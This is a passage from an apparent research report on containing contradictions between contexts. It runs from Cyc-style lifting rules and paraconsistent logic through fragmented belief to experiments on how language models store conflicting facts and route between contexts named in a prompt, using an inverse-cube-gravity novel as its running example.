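The novel's context, N, again contains a contradiction, so in classical logic every claim follows in N. R is unaffected because no rule carries claims out of N, but the system can no longer give useful answers about the novel.

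The contradiction disappears if S is only a default, which K overrides in N. Step 2 then becomes

ist(P, p) ∧ ¬ab(p, N, P) → ist(N, p), with ab(S, N, P).

An editor could instead move S out of P and into R. Either way, N ends up with F and K, and R ends up with F and S. Cups fall in both worlds, and each world has one law of gravity.

An exception for S alone may not be enough. "S and F" is also true in P, and a rule that lifted it into N would bring S with it. Lifting only the assertions that editors have written, and deriving everything else within N, avoids this problem. But an editor may also have written in P that planets stay in stable orbits for billions of years. Under an inverse-cube law, a slight nudge would send a planet in a circular orbit spiralling into its star or away from it, so this assertion needs its own exception even though it doesn't mention a law of gravity.

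Now suppose that the novel takes place on Earth and describes London accurately. To make use of this, someone adds one bridge rule:

(R : p) ← (N : p), if p is about a real place.

The rule carries over the fact that the Thames flows through London. It also carries over K, because in the novel gravity on Earth follows an inverse-cube law. The contradiction is back, because R, the context for the real world, now contains both laws.

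A more cautious rule would check R first:

(R : p) ← (N : p), not (R : ¬p), if p is about a real place.

R contains S, so it also contains ¬K, and the rule does not add K to R. However, if the novel puts an invented observatory in a real London street, and R contains nothing about observatories there, the rule adds the claim that the street has an observatory. R now contains a false claim but is still consistent, so no consistency check on R can find this leakage. The safe way to move the claim is to rewrite it as "in the novel, there is an observatory in this street".

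### Reasoning without named contexts

Logicians have also asked what one may conclude from contradictory premises that nobody has sorted into contexts. Rescher and Manor's *On inference from inconsistent premisses* (1970) starts from maximal consistent subsets, which are consistent sets of premises that would become inconsistent if one added any other premise. With mathematics held fixed, the premises S, K and F have two such subsets, {S, F} and {K, F}.

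A claim is a weak consequence of the premises if it follows from at least one maximal consistent subset, and an inevitable consequence if it follows from all of them. S and K are each weak consequences here, but "S and K" is not. F and "S or K" are both inevitable consequences. Rescher and Manor considered weak consequence too broad, since it can yield claims that contradict each other, and inevitable consequence too narrow. They proposed preferring some subsets and accepting what follows from all the preferred ones. Later logicians added variants. *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations* (Batens, 2003) lists five, three of which always give a consistent set of conclusions.

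One natural way to choose between conflicting statements is by how reliable their sources are. *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (2024) recommends believing only one of the conflicting sources when a system has to act on its information. If textbooks rank above novels, the system keeps only {S, F}. This is right for questions about the real world, but the system can no longer answer questions about how gravity works in the novel.

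Maximal consistent subsets also differ from contexts because they can mix claims from different worlds. Suppose the novel's Moon is made of glass. The premises now include "the Moon is rock" and "the Moon is glass" as well as the two laws, so there are four maximal consistent subsets. One describes the real world and another describes the novel's. The other two mix them, with a glass Moon under the inverse-square law or a rock Moon under the inverse-cube law. With *n* independent conflicts of this kind there are 2ⁿ subsets, so ten conflicts produce 1,024, only two of which are worlds that anybody described. Consistency alone can't identify those two, so somebody has to record which claims belong together, or a system has to learn it.

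Bryson Brown and Graham Priest introduced another method in *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I* (2004). It divides the premises into consistent chunks and lets only specified information pass, or permeate, from one to another. They used it to reconstruct the early calculus. To find the slope of x², an early user of calculus would take a small change δ and calculate

((x + δ)² − x²) / δ = 2x + δ.

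The calculation divides by δ, which requires that δ not be zero. It then sets δ to zero and obtains the correct answer, 2x. Together, these steps assume that δ both is and isn't zero. In Brown and Priest's version, one chunk contains "δ ≠ 0" and another contains "δ = 0". The simplified expression 2x + δ passes from the first chunk to the second, but the assumption "δ ≠ 0" does not.

Bergstra and Bethke (2014), in *Note on paraconsistency and reasoning about fractions*, state the general procedure. Let Γᵢ be the premises in chunk i, Cl(X) everything that follows from X in classical logic, and ρ(j, i) the set of sentences that may pass from chunk j to chunk i. Then

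Γᵢ⁰ = Cl(Γᵢ)

Γᵢⁿ⁺¹ = Cl(Γᵢⁿ ∪ ⋃ⱼ (Γⱼⁿ ∩ ρ(j, i))).

In each round, every chunk receives the permitted conclusions of the others, and new conclusions are derived from them within that chunk. The final answers come from one chunk chosen in advance.

Bergstra and Bethke apply this to a puzzle about fractions. One half equals two quarters, but the numerator of 1/2 is 1 and the numerator of 2/4 is 2, so equal fractions seem to have unequal numerators. They put the rules for numerators and denominators in one chunk and the rule for cancelling common factors in another. Every rule in the first chunk may pass to the second except the two that define numerators and denominators. The second chunk can then add any two fractions but cannot derive 1 = 2.

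Each chunk uses only classical logic, so the protection comes from ρ, as it does from the lifting rules in Cyc. Brown (2017), in *Paraconsistency, Pluralistic Models and Reasoning in Climate Science*, says that the method avoids triviality, where everything follows, as long as the claims that enter a chunk are compatible with the principles used there. He concedes that no formal criterion determines the right chunks or the right ρ. Logicians find them by studying which inferences scientists made and which they refused to make.

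Chris Mortensen doubts that this amounts to proof. A note in Benham, Mortensen and Priest's paper on Dirac's delta function, another useful but apparently inconsistent piece of mathematics, records that he disagrees with the method's other developers. Normally we believe a conclusion because we believe the premises, but here nobody can believe all the premises together. Mortensen therefore regards the method as a way to discover results that still need a consistent proof, which took another 30 years for the delta function. His objection is strong for mathematics, where the answer 2x is supposed to hold without qualification. It matters less for fiction, because someone who concludes "in the novel, the pull falls to an eighth" needn't believe the inverse-cube law, but it applies again if they drop "in the novel".

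### Fragmented belief

Philosophers have suggested that people's beliefs are also divided. In 1982 David Lewis wrote that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These claims are inconsistent, but he did not therefore believe everything. According to Lewis, his beliefs were divided into fragments that guided him on different occasions, and no fragment contained all three claims.

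Robert Stalnaker had a more general reason for dividing belief. He represented a person's beliefs by the set of possible worlds in which all of those beliefs are true. On this account, anyone who believes P and "if P then Q" must also believe Q, because Q is true in every world where the other two are. People would then believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, which they don't. If a person's beliefs are divided into two fragments, they can believe P in one and "if P then Q" in the other without believing Q in either.

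*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) starts by comparing an ordinary telephone directory with one sorted by number. Both contain the same entries, but only the second lets you quickly find out whose number you have. Human memory can be similar. In the paper's example, Jack can't name the person in apartment 23-H, but if someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately answers that she is the person in 23-H. There is no correct yes-or-no answer to whether Jack believes that Ogden lives in 23-H if yes means that he can answer both questions and no means that he can answer neither.

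Elga and Rayo therefore describe a mind with an access table. Each row lists a situation, such as being given an apartment number and asked for a name, and the information available to the mind in that situation. The table does not imply that the mind has stored each item in advance. In a comparison they borrow, a bookshop's customers may care only that a book arrives quickly, not whether the shop had it in stock or printed it on demand. The working definition of a stored belief as a disposition likewise leaves open how the weights produce the answer.

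Dividing a mind's beliefs may even be useful. Elga and Rayo mention Andy Egan's suggestion that creatures like us might need such division, because our senses sometimes mislead us and yet produce beliefs immediately. In an undivided mind, one such false belief would at once affect all the others.

The main objection to fragments is that if a theorist may add one whenever someone's behaviour doesn't fit, the theory would fit any behaviour and so predict nothing. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that talk of fragments, as philosophers commonly use it, doesn't refer to anything psychological. Elga and Rayo accept that an access table with too many rows would be a mere list of dispositions, but reply that the rows should be fine enough to account for what the person does and coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. They deliberately leave the underlying mechanism open,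 so two creatures with very different brains could have the same access table. Others have tried to answer the objection with evidence from psychology that human memory is divided.

Norby's objection applies in practice to language models, because anyone who sorts a model's conflicting answers into contexts after seeing them can always make every context consistent, if necessary by giving each answer its own. Elga and Rayo's reply therefore needs strengthening. Researchers should fix the contexts before they see the answers, then use some answers in each context to predict others they haven't yet seen.

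Dividing beliefs into fragments doesn't explain every failure to draw a conclusion either. Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a bad chess player who knows the rules and the position, considers both, and still chooses the worse of two moves. The rules and the position together determine which move is better, so on the fragment account one of them must have been missing from the fragment he used to decide. It seems more likely that he had both and reasoned badly.

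### Relative claims and real conflicts

Lewis's fragments differ from the contexts of the gravity example because his beliefs about the street and the railway were all about the same Princeton at the same time. When he put them together, he had to give something up, and he concluded that both ran roughly north-east to south-west. Someone who puts "S holds in reality" beside "K holds in the novel" has nothing to give up, because the claims are relative to their contexts and only appear to contradict each other when those contexts aren't fully stated.

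An unscoped conflict is one that remains when every relevant assumption is explicit. Brown describes one from the late nineteenth century. Geologists estimated the age of the Earth from rates of erosion and sedimentation, while physicists, following Lord Kelvin, treated the planet as a solid ball cooling from its melting point. Their evidence had nothing in common, but the results conflicted. One can write

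ist(geology, "the Earth is older than Kelvin's limit")

ist(Kelvin's physics, "the Earth is younger than Kelvin's limit")

and no contradiction follows. Such labels are useful to a historian, and they let both groups continue their work. They don't tell anyone how old the Earth is. A system that answered "older" to geologists and "younger" to physicists, when both wanted the actual age, would have hidden a disagreement by giving it two names.

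The contradictory biographies that Pham and colleagues used for training are closer to a conflict about a single world. A model could not have assigned their claims to the right contexts, because there were none. Contexts can stop a contradiction from spreading only when the conflicting claims belong to different contexts. Resolving a conflict about a single world takes evidence, and until there is enough, the model should say that the sources disagree.

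### Four requirements for containment

A contradiction between two contexts is contained when it does not affect the conclusions drawn in either. In the example, replacing the novel's inverse-cube law with any other law would not change any answer about the real world. Four requirements follow from the ways containment can fail.

*Context selection* requires that each question be answered under one identifiable context. Even if R and N are each internally consistent, a program could still take the launch speed for a space mission from one and the engine size from the other. To test a model, one could ask how gravity's pull changes at twice the distance, how it changes at three times the distance, and whether a planet's orbit is stable, first about the real world and then about the novel. If the model selects contexts, the wording that names the world should predict all three answers. A single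 correct answer about the novel is much weaker evidence, since the model may have learned only to say "an eighth" when the title appears.

Answers may conflict even when the context is right. *Local consistency* requires that the claims that hold in one context not contradict each other. This is a separate requirement because a context can inherit a claim by a permitted route and still end up with a contradiction, as the novel did when it inherited S with the rest of physics. In classical logic, every claim then follows in that context, which makes it useless. A language model would more likely answer "an eighth" to one wording of the question and "a quarter" to another, so a test should measure how often its answers within one context conflict. The questions should include consequences that the novel never states, such as a fall to one twenty-seventh at three times the distance. Schwarz's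 chess player is relevant here because a wrong answer may be bad arithmetic. If the model makes as many mistakes with the inverse-square law in the real world, the novel's context is probably not the cause.

The invented observatory shows why consistency isn't enough, since R remained consistent after the bridge rule added a falsehood to it. *Controlled transfer* requires that claims pass between contexts only where a sensible rule allows it. A good test in a model would use details that the novel invents and the model's other training doesn't contradict. A model trained on the novel should not assert these details about the real world more often than a copy trained without it. It should also still say that a cup falls when a character drops it. Completely sealed contexts would prevent all leakage, but the novel's context would then lack every fact that its author took for granted.

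*Independent change* requires that changing a belief in one context leave it unchanged in the others. Suppose the author revises the novel so that gravity weakens with the fourth power of distance, and developers train the model on the new edition. In Cyc, an editor would replace one assertion in N, and R would stay the same. In a model, training adjusts weights that may also produce its answers about real gravity, so a model that meets the other three requirements before the change could still fail this one. Researchers would have to ask the same questions about the real world before and after the training and compare the answers. They would also have to change a belief about the real world and check the novel. Before either test, they would have to decide which claims the two worlds share. If physicists discovered something new about how cups fall, the correction should apply in the novel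 too, and a model that kept the old claim there would have failed to transfer it.

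## What training on conflicting text leaves in the weights

A language model's training text has no labels like Cyc's microtheories, but it contains clues about which statements belong together. Most documents have a single author, and an author who holds one opinion usually holds others that go with it. A model that uses these clues will predict the next word better than one that ignores them, so training might produce something like contexts without anybody planning it.

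### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas (2022) tested this in *Language Models as Agent Models* with an artificial encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one list of statements, and type B authors believe a different list. Type O authors believe everything on both lists, even where the lists contradict each other. Each type writes a third of the articles, and each article consists of ten statements that its author believes. Nothing in the text identifies the author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small recurrent network on them. A recurrent network is an older kind of language model that reads text in order and updates an internal state as it reads.

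He then had the network write its own articles. A type A author could have written 31 per cent of them and a type B author 33 per cent, while the other 36 per cent mixed the lists as only a type O author would. A simple classifier identified the author type of unseen articles with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for type A articles, 89 per cent of what it generated was type A.

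An accuracy of 98 per cent is probably close to the maximum. If the lists are equally long and don't overlap, and each token is one statement, a type O author's first five statements all come from the same list with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16. Nobody could then tell the article from one by a type A or type B author. Type O authors write a third of the articles, so even the best possible guesser would be wrong in 1/3 × 1/16 of cases, or about 2 per cent.

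Two of the network's articles may therefore contradict each other although each is coherent. Good prediction requires this, because a network that always wrote as a type A author would predict the encyclopedia badly. Similarly, a model that gives conflicting answers in separate conversations may be continuing the text of two different authors rather than contradicting itself. A conflict within one text is better evidence of a fault, though even then the model may be imitating an incoherent author. Andreas's network reproduced the type O authors as faithfully as the others, whereas a Cyc editor who found a strict contradiction in a microtheory would have to remove it.

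The network had seen every statement on both lists, so the experiment can't show whether a model infers what an author would say about something new. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) tested this with equations, each labelled with an invented author. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one. If the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, "3 op 2" equalled 5 for some authors and 1 for others. In the training text, three authors used all four operators and four others used only three. The model then had to complete equations by those four authors that used the fourth operator.

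In one version of the training text, two of the three fully represented authors nearly always used true meanings and the third nearly always used false ones. The model extended this pattern, using the true meaning of the fourth operator for an author who had been truthful with the other three. In another version, each of the three fully represented authors was truthful about a different pair of operators. The model then used the false meaning for its most truthful author, apparently because the most similar of the three used it. Joshi and colleagues could also read both the true and false answers from the model's activations just before it answered, whichever author the equation belonged to. The model seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that fit the author.

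### Speakers with beliefs, or a model with beliefs

Andreas concluded that if the people who wrote the training text hold incompatible beliefs, we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any proposition, and that only the speakers it imitates have beliefs. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) says this might explain why editing a single fact in a model often fails to change what it says in other texts, since each text may lead the model to imitate a different speaker.

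Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a current version of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns from its original training text to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whom users talk to. They think it makes sense to ascribe beliefs to the Assistant but are less sure about ascribing them to the model, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) also attributes minds to the characters rather than the model, and argues that the characters emerge from the interaction between user and model.

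This view works best for questions on which authors are evenly divided, as they are in Andreas's encyclopedia, but on most questions they aren't. Textbooks, thrillers and cookery books all describe worlds in which a dropped cup falls, so a model will assert that it falls when writing as almost any speaker. That counts as a stored belief under this report's working definition, regardless of who we say holds it.

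Even when the text a model learned from conflicts, later training can give the model a default position. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned the model Alpaca on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Its share of truthful answers to questions about unrelated facts rose from 39 to 74 per cent. Training on false answers reduced that share to 10 per cent, and training on ordinary trivia questions did not raise it. The model could hardly have learned these facts from unrelated answers, so the training probably changed which kind of speaker it imitates when the prompt doesn't specify one. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* accepts that training aimed at truth could give a model beliefs of its own, but nobody knows how far current training does so. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) adds some evidence from inside models.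 It found that playing a historical figure changes what a model asserts much more than its internal representation of what is true.

It is therefore too strong to conclude that a model trained as an assistant believes nothing. The four requirements are the same whether a context is a microtheory or a speaker's set of opinions. The kind of context does affect what to expect from a correction, because teaching the Assistant a new fact need not change what the other characters say. A character who lived in 1850 should not reflect the correction, but one who is supposed to be alive today should.

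### Which claim wins when nothing indicates a speaker

Many prompts give little indication of whose opinion is wanted. One early explanation of how models answer them was that they tend to produce words that appeared often with the subject in training. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo and GPT-J, early open models whose training text is public. For each fact, they counted the training documents in which the subject appeared with the right answer and with possible wrong ones. In 38 per cent of its errors, GPT-J, the largest model, chose a word that appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. The figure was 95 per cent where the right answer was rarest. Asked who owns Bell Labs, for example, GPT-J answered Google, which appeared with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, rather than Nokia, which appeared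 with it in 1,744.

However, a document can mention Google and Bell Labs without claiming that one owns the other. These counts measure association, so they are weak evidence about how a model settles a conflict between two claims.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested such conflicts directly. He trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured

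share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)),

where P is the probability that the model gives to a solution and the sum covers every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50 per cent.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) preferred the correct solution in 59 per cent of comparisons. When all the errors of a given type followed one consistent false rule, that share fell to 49 per cent, so the model had no preference for the truth. The model preferred the false rule more often as it became more common, in 72 per cent of comparisons when it supplied 60 per cent of the solutions and in 90 per cent when it supplied 80 per cent. Models with up to three billion parameters also did not favour the truth over a consistent false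 rule when both were equally common. In one experiment with a different kind of false rule, however, the correct solutions were preferred in somewhat more than half of comparisons, and Krestnikov could not explain why.

All these models are small, and mathematics is a special case. Still, an inverse-cube law of gravity is the kind of consistent false rule that they failed to filter out. These results give no reason to think that training would discount a carefully written novel for being false. The novel's law may stay out of answers about real planets only because textbooks are more common, unless the model has also learned to recognise when it is dealing with the novel.

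A model can also learn to rely more on some sources than on others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is an alias for Cleopatra and "qwerty" is a random string that names a source. The training text also included questions and answers about each alias. The answers always matched the definitions from one source and never matched those from another. In a second stage, they trained the model on definitions of new aliases from both sources, without any questions. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions came from the reliable source.

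The effect was small but held up across 20 repetitions, and it was stronger in larger models. When the researchers made each source's record only 95 per cent consistent, the source's name affected what the model learned more than whether the particular definition fitted the answers. Oddly, when they asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions from a source it had never seen than on those from the reliable one.

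The model does not seem to have recorded the source of each claim. While it answered questions about an alias, a simple classifier could not tell from its activations which source had defined that alias. The classifier did succeed when the alias came before the source's name in the definition, and its failure in the usual format is only weak evidence that the information was missing. A source's reliability apparently influenced how strongly the model learned its claims, but the link to the source was then lost. In Cyc, an editor who stops trusting a source can find its claims in their microtheory, but a developer who wanted to remove one source's claims from this model would have no similar way to find them.

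*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on conflicting claims within prompts. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible claim could reverse the preference. If training works in a similar way, a preference for credible sources would not protect a model from a falsehood that is common enough in its training text.

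### Separate copies of the same knowledge

Language models separate claims that agree as well as claims that conflict. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, constructed an extreme case. A model receives text as a series of numbers, one for each word or word fragment. Howe and Wingate made up to eight copies of the same vocabulary, with a different number for "apple" in each, and used each copy to encode an equal share of ordinary English web text. The text in every copy therefore had the same grammar and described the same world. A model that discovered how the copies corresponded could learn English once and use it for all of them.

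Their models, which ranged from about one million to one billion parameters, mostly failed to do this. Howe and Wingate measured the cost as

slowdown = (steps needed with *c* copies) / (steps needed with one copy),

where both models train until they reach the same prediction error. With eight copies, a model of 42 million parameters needed 5 times as many steps at one such level. If it had learned each copy entirely separately, one would expect a slowdown of about 8, because each copy received only an eighth of the text. Prediction error also levelled off at a higher value when there were more copies, even after very long training, which suggests that duplicate knowledge was taking up room in the weights. Random noise in place of the second copy had no such cost, whereas Russian text did.

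Sharing was possible in principle. When each word, such as "apple", started training with the same internal representation in all copies, the model learned as fast as it did with a single copy. Ordinary training didn't reach this solution from the usual starting point.

Howe and Wingate tried the obvious remedy of showing the model translations. They added passages that appeared twice in a row, each time in a different copy of the vocabulary. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but for most numbers of copies this did little or nothing to reduce the penalty for keeping them separate. A model can evidently learn that two expressions correspond and still store the same information about them twice. With eight copies, the penalty fell abruptly, in a phase transition, once translations made up enough of the text. In the billion-parameter model, this happened when their share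 rose from a quarter to a half. In a smaller model, a setting that keeps the weights small during training brought on the same change with six copies. With only two copies, the case most like a bilingual model, translations never helped, and Howe and Wingate have no firm explanation for this.

In one experiment with more natural text, a model learned facts about 15,000 invented people from biographies, from questions and answers, or from both. The two formats competed for the model's capacity even though they contained the same facts. Trained on biographies alone, the model could complete 83.8 per cent of the facts in a biography. That figure fell to 51.5 per cent when it learned both formats in separate vocabularies, and to 18.8 per cent when the formats shared a vocabulary, as they normally would. The model answered nearly all the questions correctly whenever it had trained on them.

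Howe and Wingate ran most of these experiments only once, on small models, and acknowledge that the problem may disappear with scale. But they also cite signs of it in leading models. Goldman and colleagues (2025) found that such models, answering without extended reasoning, consistently failed to recall a fact in one language if Wikipedia had it only in another. Calderon and colleagues (2026) found many facts that leading models could recite in the style of an encyclopedia but could not give when asked a question.

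These divisions depend on the form of the text, whereas microtheories group statements by shared assumptions. A biography and a quiz about the same person belong in the same context, as do an English and a Chinese textbook on gravity. A novel in which gravity works differently belongs in another context, even if it is in English like the first textbook. A model that separates text by form may learn the inverse-square law twice, once in each language, and still fail to keep it separate from the novel's law.

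### One question in several languages

Disagreement between languages shows how far this happens in models that people use. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, asked four open models the same factual questions in English, German, Spanish, Swedish, Bulgarian and Korean, 20 times each. Manev compared the answers using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero if each answer is equally common in both languages and grows as the proportions diverge. The average ranged from 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. Answers differed least between languages for capital cities, at 0.13, and most for people's occupations and cities of origin, at about 0.40.

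Some of this disagreement is harmless, since a person may have two nationalities or several occupations. Manev deliberately included questions with more than one valid answer, so his distances measure changes in a model's answers, and only some of those changes are contradictions.

He also tested whether a model questioned in English could give the answers it gave in another language. He told one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, to answer from the perspective of a German, Spanish or Bulgarian speaker. In nearly every comparison, its English answers moved towards those it gave in that language. The model therefore had the information available in English too, and the language of the question had influenced which answer it gave. This is a form of context selection, but language is a poor criterion for it. The language of a question is a reasonable guide to which of a singer's two nationalities a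 reader will expect, but it should not change the answer about where the singer was born.

In other cases the model can't retrieve the information at all. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that a model's answers rarely agree across languages if it fails to match the names of the people or places involved. Cyc would have the same problem if editors entered one city under two names and never recorded that both names refer to the same city.

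Developers can reduce the disagreement between languages, but there is no single simple fix. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of further training on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Training on correct answers improved accuracy the most but not consistency. The method that improved consistency the most failed to carry over to freely written answers. A third method, which rewarded consistency across languages, carried over best and produced models whose internal workings were less specialised by language.

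### Moving and changing claims

The partitions that training produces do poorly on controlled transfer. They block some claims that they should share and let through others that they should block, because transfer seems to depend on resemblance. A fact may fail to reach another language because the model doesn't match two names. In the experiment by Joshi and colleagues, a false meaning carried over to a truthful author because that author resembled another who used it. Neither outcome follows from what the contexts assume.

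The evidence on independent change is less direct, because none of these researchers altered a claim in one context and then checked the others. Pham and colleagues came closest, using models they had trained on contradictory biographies. Their results suggest that separate sets of components retrieve the competing facts, and that the prompt determines which signal is stronger. By amplifying the components that supported one version, they made the models switch to it in 84 to 99 per cent of cases. For conflicts about real people and events, the figure was 48 to 78 per cent, and fewer components supported just one version. This makes it less likely that developers could retrain one version of a real fact without disturbing the other. However, Pham and colleagues changed only the models' activations at run time, not their weights.

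If training has produced separate copies of a fact, correcting one may leave the others unchanged. For example, if a developer corrects a scientist's birthplace using English documents, the model may still give the old answer in Korean. Cyc's editors could make this correction once, in a microtheory from which the others inherit. A developer would have to ask the question in each language to find out which answers had changed.

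## How models keep several contexts in one prompt apart

Training tends to divide what a model stores in its weights by language and format rather than by shared assumptions. Models keep contexts apart much better when the prompt names them. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives a detailed account of how they do this. "Mental space" is the linguist Gilles Fauconnier's term for the partial worlds that phrases such as "in the painting" or "Alice believes" set up. Fauconnier held that a single operation builds all these worlds, much as McCarthy used one expression, ist(c, p), for every kind of context. Formal semantics, by contrast, gives belief, time and possibility different logics.

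### A cup with two colours

A typical prompt states that a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, then ends "Consider the cup." Other prompts replace the painting with a belief, a dream, a film, the past, yesterday, a hypothetical, a possibility or somebody's report. Steele and colleagues ran these prompts on three open models of about three billion parameters from unrelated families: Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B.

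At the final word "cup", a simple classifier could read the real colour from Qwen's activations with 96 per cent accuracy and the painted colour with 94 per cent. Guessing among the four possible colours would give 25 per cent. So both colours are available at that point, but the model also needs a way to match each one to its context.

Steele and colleagues attribute this to two parts of the activations. A *value slot* at the colour word holds the value. A *router* at the object's name or in the question selects the context whose value the model will give. The difference in activations that separated painting from reality at the word "cup" also separated them at "bowl", with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy, so the router isn't specific to cups. In prompts about a film, a similar difference carried over between attributes such as height, wealth and hair, with accuracy of 83 per cent on Qwen and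 89 per cent on Pythia.

"Slot" suggests a more permanent store than the evidence supports. When a prompt described both a cup and a bowl, the classifier could read the bowl's colours at the word "cup" almost as well as the cup's own. The cup's small advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. The model seems to retrieve the value from the earlier sentence when it needs it, rather than carrying a labelled copy forward.

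### Swapping part of the activations

A classifier shows only that information is present. To test whether the model uses that information, Steele and colleagues altered it and checked whether the model's answer changed.

At each layer, a model of this size represents each word by a list of two or three thousand numbers. One can treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and look for a few directions, together called a subspace, that carry the choice of context. The number of directions is the subspace's rank. The method, Distributed Alignment Search, compares two prompts. Let *h* be the list at some position in the first prompt, and *g* the list at the matching position in a second prompt, the donor, which calls for a different context. The method replaces *h* with

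*h*′ = *h* + *RR*ᵀ(*g* − *h*),

where the columns of *R* are perpendicular directions of length one. The new list matches the donor along those directions and the original along all others. The swap succeeds if the model now names the colour that belongs to the donor's context. A search adjusts *R* about 150 times to make success more likely, without changing the model's weights. The researchers then count successes on prompts that the search did not use.

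On Qwen, swapping along one learned direction succeeded in 88 per cent of cases, along two in 97 per cent and along four in 100 per cent. On Pythia and Falcon3, one direction was enough for full control. But swapping along a random direction also succeeded in 58 per cent of cases on Qwen, because almost any swap of this size carries some of the donor's colour, so the evidence for a router is the gap between 58 and 100 per cent.

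Simpler interventions worked no better than random ones. They used the direction found by subtracting the average activations for reality from the average for the painting. Swapping along this direction succeeded in 58 per cent of cases, the same as swapping along a random direction. Adding it to the activations changed 48 per cent of answers, while 20 random directions of equal size changed between 16 and 58 per cent. The difference in averages reflects everything that differs between the two sets of prompts, much of which may be unrelated to what determines the model's answer. Artificial changes to activations can also produce combinations of values that never occur in ordinary processing.

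A search may find a way to control the model's behaviour that the model itself never uses. With no limits on the method, one could match any network to any algorithm. Steele and colleagues restrict the search to a few linear directions and compare the result with random directions, but the better safeguard is to test the result on something the search was not optimised for.

### One router for many kinds of context

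One such test is to learn a subspace from hypotheticals, such as "if things were different", and apply it unchanged to beliefs or to the past. Steele and colleagues measure the outcome as

transfer index = (success on other kinds − random success) / (success on its own kind − random success).

If a swap succeeds in 83 per cent of cases on other kinds of context, 100 per cent on its own kind and 37 per cent with a random subspace, the index is (0.83 − 0.37)/(1.00 − 0.37), or 0.73. An index of 0 means the subspace does no better on other kinds of context than a random one, and 1 means it controls them as well as its own kind. The index averaged 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon3.

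Steele and colleagues decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as evidence of one shared mechanism, and lower values that were still well above random as partial sharing. This kept them from choosing a threshold to suit their results, but 0.7 is still a convention. Single runs went as low as 0.67 on Qwen and 0.66 on Falcon3, and only Pythia would have passed a threshold of 0.75. The conclusion that much of the mechanism is shared seems secure. A subspace learned from statements about the past also controlled statements about the future, which the search had not included, in 81 to 90 per cent of cases, compared with about 30 per cent at random.

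Fiction fits the pattern least well. Paintings were the fictional case in these tests, and subspaces learned from them controlled the other kinds of context less well on all three models. Belief was no further from hypotheticals than from the other kinds of context, although formal semantics treats it as especially distinct.

Models can also handle contexts inside other contexts. For "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", models with 7 and 14 billion parameters used a different router than for what Alice believes now, and swapping one belief's router did not affect answers about the other belief. Both beliefs used largely the same value slot. The same was true for a painting of a photograph and for a painting within a belief.

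Models did poorly on one construction, in which the prompt said that somebody might believe the cup is blue but does believe it is red. They gave the right answer about the possible belief only 4 to 62 per cent of the time, and otherwise mostly answered "red". The actual context leaked into the possible one even though the prompt stated both claims.

### What the model says and what it infers

The most important result for containment comes from a prompt with only one context and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. The model can report either an object's colour or who receives it. Steele and colleagues learned one subspace that changes the reported colour and another that changes the recipient, then tested how each affected both answers.

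| Model | Subspace learned from | Reported colour changes | Recipient changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | reported colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | recipient | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | reported colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B | recipient | 29% | 100% |

After the first kind of swap, Qwen may call a blue cup red and still send it to Anna. The split is weaker on Falcon3, where changing the reported colour also changed the recipient about half the time. Pythia could not apply the rule, so its results are not evidence for or against a split. The Qwen figures come from a single run, but on both Qwen and Falcon3 the two subspaces point in clearly different directions. The average cosine between them was 0.11 on Qwen and 0.17 on Falcon3 (1 would mean they coincide).

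Controlled transfer therefore has to cover inferences as well as statements. A model that states the real law of gravity correctly might still use the novel's law in its calculations, and training that corrects its statement of the law might not change those calculations. Testing only whether the model states the law correctly would miss both faults.

This result needs caution because the prompt had only one context, so nothing could leak in from another, and because the split appeared only when the researchers interfered with the activations. Without that interference, Qwen applied the rule perfectly, and Smolin and Wilder found that capable models' statements and decisions usually agree. Both answers normally start from the same sentence. The experiment shows that they reach the output by partly separate paths, so a fault could affect one without the other, but it does not measure how often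 this happens.

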